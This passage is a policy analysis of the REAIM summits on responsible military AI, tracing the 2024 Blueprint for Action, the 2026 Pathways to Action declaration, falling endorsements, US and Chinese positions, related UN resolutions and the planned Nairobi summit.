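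In November 2024, two months after Seoul, Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should make decisions on using nuclear weapons. They said so publicly but signed no formal agreement. Their statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that China wanted to keep the option of letting AI decide on a launch.

But it does not rule out an objection to the clause itself. The Lima statement was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not everything that informs or carries out that decision. It was also between two nuclear powers, whereas the Blueprint came from a summit where most governments had no nuclear weapons, and its clause used wording that Washington had written. China's next written statement on military AI is consistent with such an objection. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*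 (2025), a submission to the UN, says that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". On its face that is firmer than paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint, but the submission never mentions nuclear weapons.

A 2025 vote showed that China is not alone in this reluctance. The General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, not even the four that had endorsed the nuclear clause in Seoul the year before (the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan). These four may have objected to other parts of the resolution, and the United States had changed presidents in the meantime.

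The vote does little to explain why China declined in Seoul when those four did not. The 2026 summit is better evidence, because Pathways to Action, the text published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has no nuclear clause and China did not endorse it either. The clause may have contributed to the 2024 refusal, but leaving it out was not enough to regain China's endorsement. The best guess is that China accepts the principle of human control over nuclear use but did not want to affirm it in a document that mentioned its rival's initiative and omitted its own.

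By including the clause, the hosts gained a statement from Pakistan, which had not endorsed the US declaration. The clause repeated an existing pledge by the United States, Britain and France, but Pakistan had not been part of that pledge. India and Israel did not endorse the Blueprint, but they had also declined the Call to Action, which did not mention nuclear weapons, so at most the clause lost the hosts China's endorsement.

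### How the hosts defended the result

South Korea called the summit a success. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), the foreign minister cited the "unequivocal support of more than 60 countries" and described the Blueprint as a foundation. He said governments would now have to turn its principles into concrete measures, and that what they built would depend on "the level of our commitment". South Korean officials planned to raise the subject at the UN General Assembly that autumn, and Kenya joined the Netherlands and South Korea in preparing the resolution on military AI.

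Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, urged everyone present to endorse the Blueprint. He said Singapore was endorsing it because it was "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint" (Singapore Ministry of Defence, *Dr Ng*, 2024). That is a sensible reason to endorse, but it also means that endorsing required Singapore to change very little.

Brekelmans was the most direct about the missing endorsements, telling Reuters that governments had to be realistic because "we will never have the whole world on board". Hoekstra, by contrast, had said in 2022 that a ban makes sense only if nearly every country joins. The two positions are compatible, since a voluntary text can be useful with fewer participants than a ban, but the Dutch could no longer present agreement between Washington and Beijing as the main achievement. Brekelmans also wrote on X that there were "no principles and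 agreements yet" and that governments needed them to confront countries that break rules. A text full of invitations to further discussion gives governments little to cite when confronting those countries.

Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research defended the slow pace. He called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon". The steady number of endorsements suggests that most governments could tolerate a step of this size, though China's refusal may seem to support his warning.

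Harjani objected that the hosts had supplied neither guidance on implementing the text nor the means to do it. For example, only a few countries have the lawyers and engineers to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, and a stricter paragraph 11 would not provide them. He proposed that each of the five hosts lead working groups, and that endorsing governments fund the Global Commission on REAIM to support implementation. He also suggested funding some of the work through regional bodies, which governments might prefer to a global structure over which they have less influence.

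This argument is strong for poorer and smaller states, and an offer of training might attract governments that see no point in endorsing another declaration. It is much less convincing for the United States or China, which already have the expertise. The wording still matters for them, because they do not resist limits for lack of lawyers. Money would also be easier to spend well if the text specified what a legal review of an AI system should contain.

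## A Coruña, 2026, and after: fewer endorsements, and neither the United States nor China

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its declaration, Pathways to Action, gives defence ministries more practical advice than the Blueprint for Action and received endorsements from far fewer governments. Firmer wording may not fully explain the drop, because the new text lacks the Blueprint's most sensitive provisions and the United States had by then begun to oppose much milder documents.

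### Firmer on procedure, weaker on control

REAIM's text has 28 paragraphs, of which 21 are recommendations.

| Subject | Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Pathways to Action, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in decisions on use | No mention |
| Use of force | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures that "relate to human judgement and control" | No mention of human control over force |
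| Legal reviews | States should develop procedures | States should conduct the reviews |
| Testing | A topic for further discussion | States should promote it and write it into procurement rules |
| Risk assessment | Risks "need to be identified, assessed and addressed" | States should "consider" assessments before deployment and update them |
| Records | Personnel should be able to trace a system's outputs | States should maintain audit trails and a way to report incidents |
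| National oversight | A topic for further discussion | States should "encourage" the naming of a focal point |
| Confidence-building | Encouraged, with little detail | Information sharing, joint exercises, visits and crisis communication, all voluntary |
| Commitments | Three paragraphs use the word "commit" | None does |

A defence ministry would have to do real work to follow these recommendations. It would keep records over a system's whole life (paragraph 18), which investigators could use after a mistaken strike. It would link each system to the uses for which it had passed tests (paragraph 15), so software tested on warships at sea would need new tests before it picked out vehicles in a city. Operators would train on a system before using it in operations (paragraph 13), and one official, perhaps a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", would coordinate the work across government (paragraph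 21).

Governments can easily avoid most of the recommendations. All 21 follow the words "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable", and several have further hedges. States would share information on their policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", and each government decides what that allows. Paragraph 18 on audit trails has no such hedge. Paragraph 16 on legal reviews refers states to their existing legal obligations, so it may add nothing for a state with no treaty duty to review its weapons.

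The biggest losses are two provisions on human control: the nuclear clause and the Blueprint's cautious wording on judgement and control when armed forces use force. Paragraph 12 partly makes up for this, since endorsers agree that decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", which applies directly to software that ranks targets. But the same paragraph makes the right degree of human involvement depend on several factors, including "the risks and benefits involved", and a commander could count speed as a benefit.

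The A Coruña text also omits the reference to the US-led Political Declaration that may have put China off in Seoul, and paragraph 3 mentions only work at the UN. China still did not endorse. Paragraph 26 may have been an obstacle, because it invites governments to promote the principles of all three REAIM declarations to their own industries, including those of the Blueprint, which China had declined to endorse. When a declaration builds on earlier ones, it is a little harder for a government that skipped one of them to endorse it.

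### From 35 endorsements to 45

On 5 February, 35 of the 85 attending states endorsed the text, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The total had reached 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had 45 names by July.

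Commentators who compare the initial figure of 35 with the 60 or so in Seoul therefore overstate the fall, but it is still large. Even if all 45 endorsers attended, they were only 53% of the states present, compared with about 71% in The Hague and two-thirds in Seoul. The Blueprint eventually had 63 endorsing governments, and at least 18 of them have not endorsed its successor.

The United States is by far the most important of these, and Brunei is another. The rest are hard to identify without a public list for Seoul, but the other eight governments that South Korea named to reporters in 2024 all endorsed again. Three of those eight, France, Britain and Pakistan, are nuclear powers. Rwanda, Iraq and Zimbabwe endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but are not on the Spanish list, while Austria is on it but was not on the Dutch one. India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel are on neither list.

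NATO members account for 24 of the 45 endorsing states, compared with 27 of the 57 in The Hague. Support fell among US allies as well as elsewhere, even though NATO had gained two members since The Hague, both of which endorsed in 2026. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not endorse.

### Why governments held back

Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) notes that the absent governments have issued no official statements about their decisions, but argues that the notable absences cannot be separated from the shift to more detailed measures. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. She was well placed to know, and her account is the best direct evidence that firmer wording lost REAIM endorsements. However, Reuters did not say which governments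 she meant or which paragraphs bothered them.

It is a poor explanation for the United States, whose own 2023 declaration was firmer than Pathways to Action. American policy had changed since then. In January 2026, a month before the summit, the Pentagon released an AI strategy that *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) describes as putting speed ahead of traditional oversight and certification. The strategy directs the armed forces to deploy the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using systems that do not reliably do what their operators intend.

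A Pentagon following that strategy would have trouble with a declaration that recommends risk assessments, certification and a training phase before use. But milder wording probably would not have helped much. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution that did little more than arrange three days of talks on military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation calling it a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. There is some room for doubt, because Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role, as Just Security pointed out after talks in Geneva in June.

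Relations between the United States and Europe may explain some of the other absences. Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about those relations made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, and RSIS mentions fears in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland. Ariga writes that some states were wary of endorsing principles that might later conflict with American or Chinese policy. The absence of Poland and the Baltic states fits this explanation, since they rely heavily on American protection against Russia. But Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed, so the pattern is only suggestive.

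RSIS also blames the delay. The summit was due in the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum while they waited. The Greenland crisis and the Pentagon's strategy both came during the delay, and they probably mattered more than the few extra months themselves. An earlier summit might have kept some of the hesitant allies, but it would have been less likely to keep the United States, which was already voting against the UN resolution that autumn.

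Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, gave a more general explanation. He told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if they cooperated. He meant that governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries do not. He said Russia and China were "moving very fast", which he thought made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

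The comparison fits limits on targeting or autonomy better than it fits most of Pathways to Action. An army benefits from testing its software and training its operators even if its rivals do neither. Where the dilemma does apply, softer wording does not solve it, because governments need some evidence that their rivals are holding back too. The visits and information sharing in paragraph 23 could provide a little of that evidence, but they are optional, the hosts did not invite Russia, and China did not endorse the document.

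### What the expert commission asked for

The hosts had more ambitious advice available in *Responsible by Design*, the report that the Global Commission on REAIM published in September 2025. Five of the Commission's members presented it in A Coruña. The Dutch government launched the Commission at the 2023 summit, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies runs its secretariat.

The Commission's approach depends on bringing engineers, companies, lawyers and officers into the process alongside diplomats. HCSS (2026) reports that the secretariat held a workshop the day before the summit on assigning responsibility at each stage of a system's life. Participants used a management chart that records who does the work, who answers for it, and who must be consulted or informed. A company may train a model, officials may test and buy it, and an officer may then use it for something none of them planned.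 People from all three groups are more likely to notice where nobody is responsible. Endorsers accepted this argument in paragraph 5 of Pathways to Action, which describes REAIM's mix of participants as its main value.

This kind of breadth differs from a long list of endorsing states, and hosts can achieve it without weakening the text. However, engineers and lawyers cannot commit a government to anything.

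RSIS found that the declaration took up only two of the Commission's five core recommendations. Those were to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. The other three were a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. In paragraph 4, endorsers "take note" of the report, which does not mean they accept it.

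RSIS considers the omissions unsurprising, since permanent bodies cost money and nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Reluctance to accept such conditions does not fully explain the omissions, because four nuclear-armed states had endorsed the nuclear clause in Seoul, although that clause was voluntary and the Commission wanted a treaty.

It is unclear why the hosts did not repeat the Seoul clause. They may have wanted to make endorsement easier for France and Britain, which had both voted in 2025 against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Both endorsed Pathways to Action, but they had also endorsed the Blueprint, which contained the clause. If the hosts hoped that leaving it out would keep the United States among the endorsers, it did not.

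RSIS points out that middle powers started REAIM and can sustain it without the superpowers. It suggests that any future summit move away from declarations and focus on implementing safeguards. Just Security is more positive about the text. It welcomes the move from abstract debate to usable recommendations and sees much of the Commission's thinking in the text.

Ariga would instead apply pressure through Pax Silica, a US-led group that tries to secure supply chains for AI and computer chips. Washington needs the factories and equipment of the other members, which include the Netherlands and South Korea. Ariga wants such countries to make access to joint projects conditional on shared standards for testing, auditing and reporting incidents. These standards resemble several recommendations in Pathways to Action, but a country that ignored them would lose access to the projects. Ariga acknowledges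 that these allies also depend on American software and weapons, which Washington could threaten to withhold in return.

### Wider support at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile found far more support at the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament committee approved their first resolution on military AI in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions and only Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The 2025 resolution had 63 co-sponsors when the two governments introduced it, and received 167 votes in favour and 5 against. China voted for it, while the United States switched to opposing it, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi.

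The committee adopted a third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which may give governments something closer to the permanent forum the Global Commission wanted.

These totals are almost three times what any REAIM declaration has achieved, but the resolutions call for much less. The 2024 text encouraged states to pursue efforts to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. The 2025 text called on them to meet and talk. A government can support both without accepting any commitment on how its forces test software or choose targets. Even so, the United States and Russia voted against the 2025 text, which suggests that no weakening of the language would have won their support that year.

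China supported the UN resolution in late 2025 but declined to endorse Pathways to Action a few months later. Some observers think the UN track drew governments away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the same two countries sponsor both and intend them to be complementary. RSIS describes the sponsors' aims well, but China, which had argued since 2023 for dealing with the subject at the UN, may still have seen less reason to endorse a summit text once the UN offered an alternative.

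The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, but most thought further talks would be useful. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process and many had in mind a working group open to all members. China supported a new process and criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies.

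Russia called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. The complaint about membership has some merit, since the hosts exclude Russia because it invaded Ukraine, and more than half of the governments on the Spanish list belong to NATO. But REAIM cannot impose anything, and dozens of governments have attended its summits and declined to endorse.

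Russia proposed moving the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member and decides by consensus. The United States had already prevented that body from meeting formally in 2026, so Russia risked little with the proposal. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule could make the United States and Russia more willing to join a new UN process, since each could block anything it disliked. The sponsors would then gain participation by giving both countries a veto. According to The Washington Post, the two used the same veto to strip safeguards from the CCW draft in September.

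### Nairobi and Shenzhen

Kenya announced in Geneva in June that it would host a fourth REAIM summit, which will take place in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to Kenya's Ministry of Defence in *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last summit. The Nairobi summit will be the first in Africa. Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*, quotes Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, as saying that it will focus on practical implementation, including training and stronger institutions.

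This is close to what RSIS recommended, and it gives governments with small defence ministries a reason to attend that does not depend on wording. Only four African governments (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) are on the Spanish list, so many more could join. If Kenya does want a fourth declaration, it could ask governments to report which recommendations they have carried out, which would add some follow-up without reopening the arguments over nuclear weapons.

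The United States and China have since found some agreement outside REAIM. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the same week that the CCW's members ended their conference without committing to a binding accord. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

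If Bessent's account is right, both powers accept in general terms a principle that they declined to endorse in A Coruña. That would suggest they objected less to human involvement than to the other recommendations or to the forum. But the evidence for his account is thin. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The earlier understanding between Xi and Joe Biden on nuclear weapons was narrower but better documented, since the White House and the Chinese government both included it in their written accounts, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in 2024.

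Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". An officer who approved the start of a bombing campaign would arguably satisfy his description even if software then chose every target.
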